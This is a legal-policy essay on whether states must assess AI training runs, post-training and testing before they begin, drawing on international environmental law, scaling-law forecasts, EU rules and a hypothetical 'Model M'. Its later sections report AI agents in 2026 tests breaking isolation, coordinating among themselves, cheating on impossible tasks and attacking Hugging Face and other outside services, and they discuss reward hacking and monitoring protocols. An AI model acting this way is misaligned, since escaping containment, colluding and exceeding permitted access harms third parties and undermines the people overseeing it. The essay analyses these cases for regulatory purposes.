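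But the resolution does not bind states, and its drafters wanted to develop the law as well as clarify it. It also covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and it defines the environment by natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals. A model that disabled another country's hospitals would fall outside it, however lawyers interpret the word "permitting".

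### Whether the duty covers AI

The 2001 articles raise the same difficulty because they cover only "physical consequences". The International Law Commission explains that these consequences must follow from the physical nature of the activity and in response to a natural law, not from an intervening policy decision. In its example, the articles cover the inherent risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the use of those weapons in war, because that would result from a later decision.

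By analogy, a model's attack on a foreign power station would be closer to the accidental explosion if nobody told the model to do it, and closer to the use of the weapons if a criminal ordered it. Even the first case is doubtful, because the model acts through software, and a computer intrusion is hard to describe as a response to natural law. The heat and emissions from a data centre are physical in the ordinary sense, but they are not the main reason people want to assess advanced models.

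Other harms fit the text of the articles less closely. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The harm there was to his reputation. Another example is a medical chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia builds on an American open model and that gives patients wrong advice. This could make a patient ill, but only if the patient believed the advice and acted on it. Tran also includes cyberattacks and military systems that start or worsen a conflict, which could cause enormous physical damage. So it makes little sense to ask whether the articles cover "AI harm" as a single category.

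The case against extending the customary duty rests on the Court's past statements and the lack of state practice, as well as on the articles. In both *Pulp Mills* and the 2015 judgment, the Court spoke of damage to the environment of another state. Its climate opinion applied the duty to harm with countless causes, but the climate is still part of the environment. No government has an established practice of assessing training runs for harm abroad, and the voluntary American review suggests, if anything, that the United States does not regard even a pre-release assessment as a legal obligation.

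The first argument in favour is that the Commission adopted the physical limit to keep its project manageable and to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies. It was choosing what to cover in one document and did not find that states owe no diligence elsewhere. The articles also define harm to include damage to people and property as well as the environment. The Commission cited two old treaties on radio and broadcasting as examples where a need to assess effects on other countries is implicit. One of them, from 1936, prohibited broadcasts intended to incite people in another country against its internal order, a harm very different from air or water pollution.

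The 2015 judgment traces the duty of prevention to an even broader principle in *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. Under that principle, a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It would be odd if this protected a river from a paper mill but not a country's power grid from an AI system.

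Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid the environmental limit by arguing that the right to life and the precautionary principle require states to regulate AI. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay where serious harm is possible. Their argument concerns human extinction and does not depend on proof that it is likely. They accept that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, so it is a weak basis for a precise procedural rule. Even if they are right, a general obligation to regulate AI would not require a government to finish an assessment before pretraining begins.

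The duty not to allow serious harm from one's territory probably already covers some AI activities. The more specific duty to assess those activities beforehand has much less support, because nearly all of the practice behind it concerns the environment. A state's best test case in court would involve an AI system that caused obvious physical damage abroad without a human ordering the attack, and a government that had been warned about such systems but had never asked its developers what they were training.

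## The pretraining run as the assessed project

Pretraining mostly meets the purpose test for belonging to a larger project. A newly pretrained model can do little reliably except continue text, so developers pretrain to get a model they can post-train, use and sell. On this reasoning, the run is to an AI model roughly what the foundations were to the Botnia mill, and the assessment has to come before the run even if the run itself harms nobody.

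But that reasoning comes from a river treaty, so the case for assessing before pretraining also needs support from facts about training. Supporters can argue that developers commit most of their money at this point, that a dangerous ability can be stolen or misused as soon as it exists, and that data and security are easiest to change before training begins.

### Money, theft and training data

The claim about money is wrong as it stands. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research with the cost of the final runs behind their released models, including both pretraining and post-training. The final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models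 that the companies never released. These are rough estimates, and they measure money rather than computing operations, but the errors are unlikely to be large enough to raise a share of about a tenth to more than half.

Press figures can give the opposite impression. Epoch AI, the research group that published this comparison, cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion "training" its models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. Epoch AI takes the $4.1 billion to cover all of Anthropic's research computing.

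At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, Model M's pretraining would cost between $520 million and $1.04 billion. The company can't recover that money once the run is finished, which is a decent reason to examine the plan beforehand. If spent money makes a company unwilling to stop, there is also a case for assessing even earlier, when the company plans its research and orders its computers. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would pay for Model M's pretraining nearly fifty times even at the higher price. But spending on computers is a weaker reason for assessment, because a company that cancels Model M can train something else on the same chips, whereas a half-built pulp mill has few other uses.

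The claim about theft is logically sound, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adds that a company may discover only through its own tests that a model is too dangerous to release. By then the weights are on its computers, where a thief could copy them or an employee could release them by mistake. At two bytes per parameter, Model M would take up four terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The essay's example is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, but Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers, so the case shows the danger of sharing weights more than of training a model.

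An assessor can judge much of this risk from the developer's security, without knowing what the model will be able to do. Misuse by a thief is legally harder to cover than harm that nobody ordered during testing, because the misuse depends on a later human decision.

The claim that changes take the least time and money before the run holds up best. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers do most of their risk work while still planning the final run. Strong containment takes a long time to put in place, and staff working to meet a release date are more likely to compromise on safety. If Model M's developer decided after pretraining that it should have left out some of the data, a complete correction would take another 145 days and at least another $520 million.

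Leaving material out of the training data may not prevent a model from helping with a biological weapon. Campos and colleagues point out that a model able to take in long documents may use information the user supplies, even if its training data contained none. A developer can also change the data partway through a run, so it can still decide what to leave out after training starts.

### What a developer can forecast

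The main objection to assessing a model before pretraining is that nobody can measure a model that does not yet exist. A mill's engineers know how much effluent a given design produces, but a developer finds out what a model can do largely by training it. On this view, an early assessment would be guesswork, and officials would do better to wait until the model has been trained.

Some things are predictable, though. Total compute follows from the plan. So, within limits, does the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text outside its training data. Researchers forecast the loss with a scaling law, an equation that they fit to smaller models. The most common form is:

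L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here L is the loss, p the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments. If the developer divides its compute optimally between p and d, the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a+b). If a and b are both 0.3, the power is −0.15, and ten times as much compute cuts the removable loss by about 29%.

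In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small the experiments can be. They fitted the equation to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. This worked only when they searched very thoroughly for good training settings. With 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not estimate the law reliably; with 64, they could see the law but not estimate it precisely; with 256, their estimate was accurate. They also warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. Their test model was about eight times the size of the largest model they had fitted. Model M would be about 7,500 times the size of the test model, though a large developer can run much bigger experiments.

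An assessor needs to know what a model can do, and abilities change unevenly as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 standard tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. The same task could show a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an erratic one in another's.

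*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula. But the network relies partly on the model's scores from earlier in training, so it is of little use before the run starts. A low average error can also hide a large error on a single task where the score suddenly jumps.

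Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports a method for forecasting reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Given one case that will lead to cheating and one that won't, the method ranks the two correctly about 82% of the time. It too relies on signals from training already under way.

Before a run, existing models are probably the best guide to the new model's abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. A company repeating an earlier run on a slightly larger scale can therefore predict a good deal. But when the new model's loss will be lower than that of any earlier model, the company has no equivalent model to compare it with, and such models need assessment most. Post-training makes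 prediction even harder because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, it can substantially change a model's scores with no change in pretraining compute.

These measurements mostly cover ordinary tasks such as answering common-sense questions, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how wrong a forecast might be about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Before pretraining, an assessment of Model M could therefore state its compute precisely, predict its loss within a fairly narrow range, and predict its dangerous abilities only within a wide one. An American court once had to decide whether a study with similar gaps was worth requiring.

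### The breeder reactor case

In the early 1970s, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of their major actions. The agency accepted that it had to write one for each large facility, but resisted writing one for the research programme as a whole. A group of scientists sued, and in 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the programme needed its own statement without further delay. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) said the ruling went significantly beyond the court's earlier decisions because it moved attention from individual projects to the earliest phases of a programme.

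Judge Wright (1973) wrote in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc., Appellant, v. Atomic Energy Commission* that a very early statement would be full of generalities, while a very late one would be accurate but no help, because the agency would have spent the money and lost its alternatives. The law called for "predictions, but not prophecy". Wright told agencies to weigh four things: how likely the technology was to become practical and how soon, how much useful information existed, how far the programme was closing off other options, and how severe the effects might be.

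President Nixon had promised a demonstration plant for the reactor by 1980, and Wright did not regard ten years as remote. Model M would take 145 days to pretrain, and its developer would be unlikely to pay for the run without expecting to use the result. The timing therefore supports early assessment more clearly for Model M than it did for the reactor. The court was too confident about the reactor. Congress cancelled the demonstration plant in 1983, and the hundreds of commercial breeders the agency had predicted were never built.

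Better information was available about the reactor than about an AI model. The agency had already estimated how much radioactive waste one plant would produce in a year and how many plants there would be, so it could work out the total. An AI model has no comparable unit of harm. But the agency had also complained that a statement would require a crystal ball, and Wright's answer applies well to AI developers. He observed that the agency had used a cost-benefit analysis reaching past the year 2000 to persuade Congress to fund the programme, so its forecasts were good enough for environmental planning too.

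Model M's developer likewise stakes at least half a billion dollars on its forecasts, so it can't plausibly claim to have no idea what the training run will produce. It does have a partial defence, because to justify the investment it only needs to be right that the model will be better overall, whereas an assessor needs to be right about a few dangerous skills.

On whether the programme closed off other options, Wright noted that it cost over $100 million a year and that the agency admitted it had slowed work on alternatives. He also reasoned that money invested in a technology creates pressure to use it. Model M's run closes off fewer options, since the developer can use the chips for other work and delete the weights. Still, the run largely fixes what the model learns from, and few companies would delete a working model that had cost them so much. This factor therefore only slightly favours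 an early assessment.

The agency expected 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would remain hazardous for hundreds of years. The severity of Model M's possible effects depends on how it compares with earlier models. If the developer's previous model came close to giving amateurs real help with a biological weapon, Model M's possible effects are at least as grave as those of the waste. If Model M is a slightly larger version of a model that millions of people have used without serious harm, its possible effects are probably less grave.

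On balance, a run that goes well beyond earlier models should therefore have a full assessment before pretraining, despite the poor information. A short check should be enough for a run that mostly repeats what others have done. Wright thought an agency could wait if it was really too early to assess a project, but that it should review the question regularly, perhaps every year, and give reasons for waiting. He also expected a statement to point out what was still unknown, and said the agency could amend it later. That largely answers the objection about measurement, because an assessment before pretraining can be useful without being final.

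The ruling has limited authority here because NEPA is a domestic statute about federal actions and Model M is a private project. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court also rejected using this kind of balancing to require an impact statement before an agency has made a proposal. That may matter less for a training run, which has a budget, a dataset and a start date by the time it launches, and so is a proposal in any ordinary sense.

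### A comparison with solar geoengineering

International lawyers have a similar disagreement about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. The best-known proposal is to have aircraft spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody is doing this on a large scale, but it could harm countries that never agreed to it by disrupting the monsoon or damaging the ozone layer. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) asks how far the duty to prevent cross-border harm limits the development of the technology before anyone uses it.

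On the strictest reading, states may not develop a technology that is incompatible with the duty. A more moderate reading allows development under safeguards, most of them procedural. The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere come close to this reading because they call for caution, openness and an environmental impact assessment. On the most permissive reading, the law regulates only side effects, so states may develop the technology if they take care to reduce the harm. Sulyok rejects this reading because the duty concerns the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened.

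Even the permissive reading requires a prior assessment, so there is less disagreement on that point than the debate suggests. It is unclear whether the assessment must come before research or only before use. Sulyok leaves open whether the two call for the same level of care. Governments seem to distinguish between them, as the EU, the United States and China fund research but do not openly support deployment. In December 2024, the EU's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, but not on all research.

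Two of Sulyok's points need qualifying. She cites the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain AI practices, as a precedent for banning technology in advance. But the Act prohibits selling and using AI systems for those practices, not training them. She also writes that no court has found a breach of the preventive side of the duty where no harm had occurred. The International Court of Justice came close in its 2015 road judgment, when it found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess but rejected Nicaragua's claim that the road had caused significant harm.

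The case for early assessment is in one way stronger for AI than for spraying particles to alter the climate. The particles and the aircraft design don't affect the climate until someone sprays the particles, whereas trained weights are already the working product, and a thief could run them the day they were stolen. But the strict reading makes most sense for technologies whose use would almost inevitably harm other countries, and that isn't true of most AI models. The comparison therefore gives little support for prohibiting Model M's training, but reasonable support for studying the risks first.

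### Early notice in the EU and a vetoed bill in California

Regulators have so far asked for much less than a study. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pretraining run, which the Commission treats as the beginning of the model's lifecycle. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

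Model M's training compute would be fifty times the threshold, yet its notice could be very short. The developer would report 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it reached that number. The notice isn't an assessment, because it need not cover possible harm, alternatives or other countries. It isn't a request for permission either, since the developer can start the run without a reply. A developer that made its estimate the day before launch could apparently send the notice almost two weeks into the run.

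The Commission asks for forecasts only when a developer argues that its model should escape the stricter rules because it won't match the most advanced models. The developer should then supply evidence such as predicted benchmark scores. Oddly, the Commission may therefore receive forecasts about less capable models but none about the most capable, whose developers accept the stricter rules. Those rules require continuous risk assessment over the model's lifecycle, but the Commission dates the lifecycle from the start of the pretraining run, so the duty doesn't clearly require anything to be finished beforehand.

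Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests a fuller notice. The paper starts from a promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks at those stages "as appropriate". Under Belfield's proposal, companies would share the run's expected dates and compute, a description of the data, the location and security of the computers, the abilities they expect, and who will test the model and for how long. Governments could check these items against one another and, for example, ask a company that reported an enormous run why it expected no new abilities.

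Belfield acknowledges that competitors could learn a good deal from the dates and compute, and attackers from the security arrangements, so some of the information should go only to trusted recipients such as the company's home government. The paperwork should be a small burden, because the company already has the answers. With this information, a government could make the preliminary check that the International Court of Justice described in 2015, but a state at risk of harm might see only the public part.

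California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Later, before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, ties its reports on individual models to deployment instead.

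SB 1047 sensibly separated precautions before training from tests afterward. A developer can arrange security and the ability to shut a model down without knowing exactly what the model can do, but can't test its abilities until it exists. However, the state's attorney general would have received a copy of the protocol without having to approve it, and nobody would have had to forecast the model's abilities or consider a smaller run or different data. For Model M, a prior assessment would need to cover both the forecast and the alternatives, and its government would need to read the results before the run began.

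## Later training by the same developer: part of the project or a major change

After pretraining, Model M's developer keeps training it for weeks or months before release, and often resumes after release. A government that assessed Model M before pretraining must decide whether that assessment also covers the later training. That depends largely on how much the later training adds and whether anyone could have predicted it.

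### What reinforcement learning adds

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning trains it to give the kind of answer people like. Reinforcement learning trains it on tasks that software can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit increases in this last kind of training with the major gains of late 2025.

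*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set-up in which the model attempts the same problem 16 times. Software scores each attempt 1 or 0, then subtracts the average of the 16 scores. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore only works on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

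Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 chip-hours on it for its R1-Zero model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. At 3.75% of Model M's pretraining compute, reinforcement learning alone would take about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold for high-impact models. Ten times that amount would be more than a third of the pretraining compute.

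Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that leading developers in general now do the same, but a single coding model is weak evidence for that. According to Epoch AI, there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales.

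The gain in ability from post-training is also hard to isolate. Between two versions, Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 80.8% to 87.6% on a test of fixing software bugs. Digital Applied attributes the rise to post-training, but only Anthropic knows how much of it post-training caused. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

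*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where software can check every move. The researchers pretrained small models on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Both sides are therefore partly right. The distinction may not matter much to a state at risk of harm, because a model that finds a way into a power grid's computers nine times in ten is far more dangerous than one that does so once in a hundred.

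### Whether an early assessment could have foreseen the gains

Some of the gain is predictable. In the chess experiments, the models' loss at the end of pretraining closely predicted their scores after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model they trained on maths.

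Developers can forecast the loss before pretraining, so in principle they can forecast the result of reinforcement learning too. Shen and colleagues combined the two forecasts to compare training plans without carrying them out. But their largest plans used 10^21 FLOP, and Model M's pretraining would use 500,000 times as much.

Khatri and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, using over 400,000 chip-hours in total. They found that success rates during reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve:

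R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after the developer has used compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and extended to 100,000 closely matched the later results.

This method needs data from the run itself, so nobody could use it before pretraining, when Model M's reinforcement learning would be at least 145 days away. The ceiling also depends on details the developer may not have settled by then. In one experiment, using more precise numbers in the model's final-layer calculations raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones.

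The curve is also an average over many problems. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report, 张 covers a podcast with three AI researchers. One of them thinks that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that the total looks smooth only because it averages dozens of such jumps. The three also tried to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than most of the industry expected a year earlier. An assessor who relied on expert opinion then would probably have underestimated how well it would work.

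Before pretraining, an assessor could therefore have warned that later training would add a great deal to the model's capabilities. If the developer had already fixed its methods and budget, the assessor might even have estimated the average gain. But the assessor could not have known which dangerous skills would improve sharply.

Assessing the model again after pretraining would be more informative. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, assessors should give the pretrained model many attempts at each task and treat even one success as a warning that later training could make the skill reliable. They would still miss some skills because, as Epoch AI points out, reinforcement learning can also enable a model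 to do tasks it could not do before, however much computing power it used when run.

### Treating later training as part of one project

Under the purpose test drawn from *Pulp Mills*, reinforcement learning on Model M is clearly part of the project, because it has no use apart from Model M. The European Commission reached a similar result for a different reason in its July 2025 guidelines. It observed that developers compress models, merge them and train one from another, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore treats everything the same developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model, even after release. Model M would remain the same model even if its developer spent more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

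The European Commission first proposed a quite different rule in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a working document from April. A developer's own later training would have produced a "distinct model" if it significantly changed the systemic risk, and the Commission would have presumed such a change above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning at DeepSeek's share would have taken Model M to about six times that figure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, points out that the final version keeps a compute test only for outsiders who modify a model.

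The EU rule gives only limited support to the one-project view in international law. The guidelines do not bind developers, and the Commission was deciding how a developer should organise its duties for each model, not when a government must give permission.

The one-project view also has a practical problem, which is that a developer may not know at the first assessment how much later training it will do. A mill's first assessment can cover its water supply because the engineers know roughly how much water the mill will use. Model M's developer might plan to use 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then use 40% after seeing good results.

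### Treating later training as a major change

Article 6 of the 2001 articles requires fresh authorization for major changes of plan. In its commentary, the International Law Commission lists examples such as adding production capacity, using a new technology on a large scale in an existing activity, and altering a runway so that aircraft take off and land in another direction. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is much like adding capacity. Giving the model new tools is more like altering the runway, since the danger may fall on different people even if the total danger does not rise.

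A separate clause covers a change that turns a harmless activity into a risky one. During pretraining, a model only predicts text, so it can do little harm to another country unless it is stolen. During reinforcement learning, developers often let the model run code and use other tools, so it may cause damage before training ends. A government that considered the pretraining run too safe to assess would have to reconsider whether an assessment is needed before reinforcement learning begins.

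EU law is roughly similar. The Commission counts the compute used for later training and for generating private synthetic data towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the second stage would bring the model under the stricter rules, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

The two treatments can be reconciled, because whether later training is part of the project depends on what the first assessment described. If it described the reinforcement learning, including its approximate size and the tools involved, then carrying out that training is part of the project. If the developer later decides on a much larger run, that is a change, and it may be a major one. If nobody assessed the pretraining run, the government can't claim that an earlier assessment already covers the later training.

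The choice of label also matters less than it seems, because either one leads to another assessment. Although the Commission treats all of the developer's work as one model, it expects more thorough risk assessment at regular intervals and "before key decisions" in the model's lifecycle. Starting Model M's largest reinforcement learning run would very likely count as a key decision. Even under the April draft, a new version of the same model could have needed a new risk assessment.

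The main difference is who decides. Under the EU rule, the developer may carry on after assessing the risk, whereas a major change under Article 6 must wait for the government's permission and sometimes for other states' replies.

### What would make a change major

To judge whether a change to an AI model increases or alters its risk, a regulator could look at the compute added, the ability gained, the model's tools and autonomy, or the safeguards removed. Two invented training runs show how these measures differ. In the main run, the developer of Model M uses 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the model's maths and coding. In a later run, it uses only 10^23 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the pretraining compute, to teach the model to work alone for days with a web browser and a command line. The model's success rate at breaking into simulated company networks rises from 5% to 60%. This smaller run would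 take about three days on 1,000 of the chips used to pretrain Model M.

Compute is the easiest measure to apply, because the developer knows the figure in advance. But the Commission's draft threshold would cover the main run and not the small one, which is 30 times too small, and its one-third rule for outsiders would cover neither. Small runs can have large effects. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed open models with far less than a third of the original compute. Total compute can also mislead. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53.

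A standard based on ability is much closer to the law's purpose. It would cover the small run, and would cover the main run only if better coding made the model better at something dangerous. But authorization must come before the change, and the developer can't measure the gain until afterward. Testing during the run helps, especially since Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a run from the first. If a dangerous skill can improve as suddenly as the podcast researcher described, though, the developer needs to test often and stop the run as soon as a score passes an agreed level.

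New tools and greater autonomy don't have this timing problem because the developer chooses them, so this measure would catch the small run before it started. Some evidence suggests that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as the amount. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Letting a model work longer could therefore be a major change even with no further training. But this measure would miss a run that taught a model without tools to give better advice on making a pathogen.

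Removing safeguards may need almost no compute. If the first assessment judged Model M acceptable because it refuses requests for help with weapons, a version that complies with them is a major change even if its abilities are identical. Neither invented run removes a safeguard, so this measure would miss both. The measure also needs an exception for versions with fewer refusals that only a few testers use, under close control, because a state at risk of harm benefits from those tests.

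No single measure is enough, but the commentary suggests a way to combine them. It says that taking an existing activity above its allowed threshold may count as part of a major change. The first assessment could therefore set limits on the compute for later training, the tools, the length of unsupervised work and the scores on dangerous tasks, and list the safeguards that must stay in place. The developer would need new permission only to go beyond those limits. The small run would need that permission before it began, because it would exceed the limits on tools and unsupervised work.

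Such limits would also allow for frequent updates, which separate permits could not keep up with. According to Zhang's podcast report, Cursor tests a new version of Composer every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. Cursor could test nearly 900 versions in the six months that other states may take to reply to one notice.

### The pause of August 2026

A government can require an assessment before reinforcement learning only if the developer can delay that stage. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. One reason was that its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). The other was early evidence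 that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's own safety rules.

OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. This was close to a prior assessment of a single stage, although OpenAI set the terms itself and did not need government permission to resume. The company acknowledged that the stricter security was costly and delayed its research.

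The pause shows that starting a large run is a real decision, which a developer can postpone without losing the pretrained model. But it doesn't make reinforcement learning a separate project, just as nobody concluded that the unbuilt part of ENCE's mill was a different mill when the company stopped work on it in 2006.

The reasons for the pause also support assessing this stage separately. Fortune reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had traced such incidents partly to their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to cheat or do damage to get a higher score. An assessment of the pretraining data would not have found a fault in those environments, which the developer may not have built until months later.

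Other developers might not stop voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic may have been right, but a neighbouring state would have had only the company's word for it.

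## Testing and internal use before release

The incidents of summer 2026 count against a government waiting until release to ask its own questions about a model, because the tests themselves were the dangerous activity. One of OpenAI's tests did harm outside the company before OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning that August. The case for waiting is that developers test a model partly to learn whether they can safely release it, so a government might treat testing as part of the assessment.

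### The escapes of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack software, including at least one internal model that the public could not use. Three outside researchers, two of them from the independent evaluator METR, later examined the records on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway, and from 8 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to cheat on the test, often because their own task was impossible. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring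 worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a similar case at Anthropic, which disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes two more cases. A Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details it took to be part of the exercise. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

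Harm of this kind crosses borders easily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, notes that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the July attack affected customers in the EU. It is less clear how badly it affected them, so the harm might not count as "significant". It is also unsettled whether the customary duty covers harm done through software. But the duty to assess depends on the risk beforehand, and hundreds of cooperating agents that can break into a widely used platform could have done much worse. Nobody ordered the attack, which makes it legally closer to an accidental explosion than to the deliberate use of a weapon.

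An assessment due only at release would have come after the harm, at least for the internal model. Testing is part of the project under the purpose test from *Pulp Mills*, because it has no use apart from the model. A state therefore can't justify starting tests early by calling them preliminary. This seems circular, since the assessor needs test results and nobody may test until the assessment is finished.

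An assessor can ask different questions before and after a test. Beforehand, the assessor only has to judge the test itself: how many agents will run, what they could reach if the barriers failed, and who can stop them. The results can then inform a later assessment of internal use or release. For the assessment before the test, the best guide is what earlier models did in similar tests. An assessor in June could have drawn on the RubyGems incident if OpenAI had reported it. According to Soares, the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act requires.

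### Whether better containment would have been enough

One reply is that the July test needed better barriers, and that an earlier assessment would only have added paperwork. The timing partly supports this. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI introduced in August, as Fortune describes them, software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must halt the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents had been communicating for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face, so staff would have had plenty of time to stop the test if monitoring had flagged those messages as a problem.

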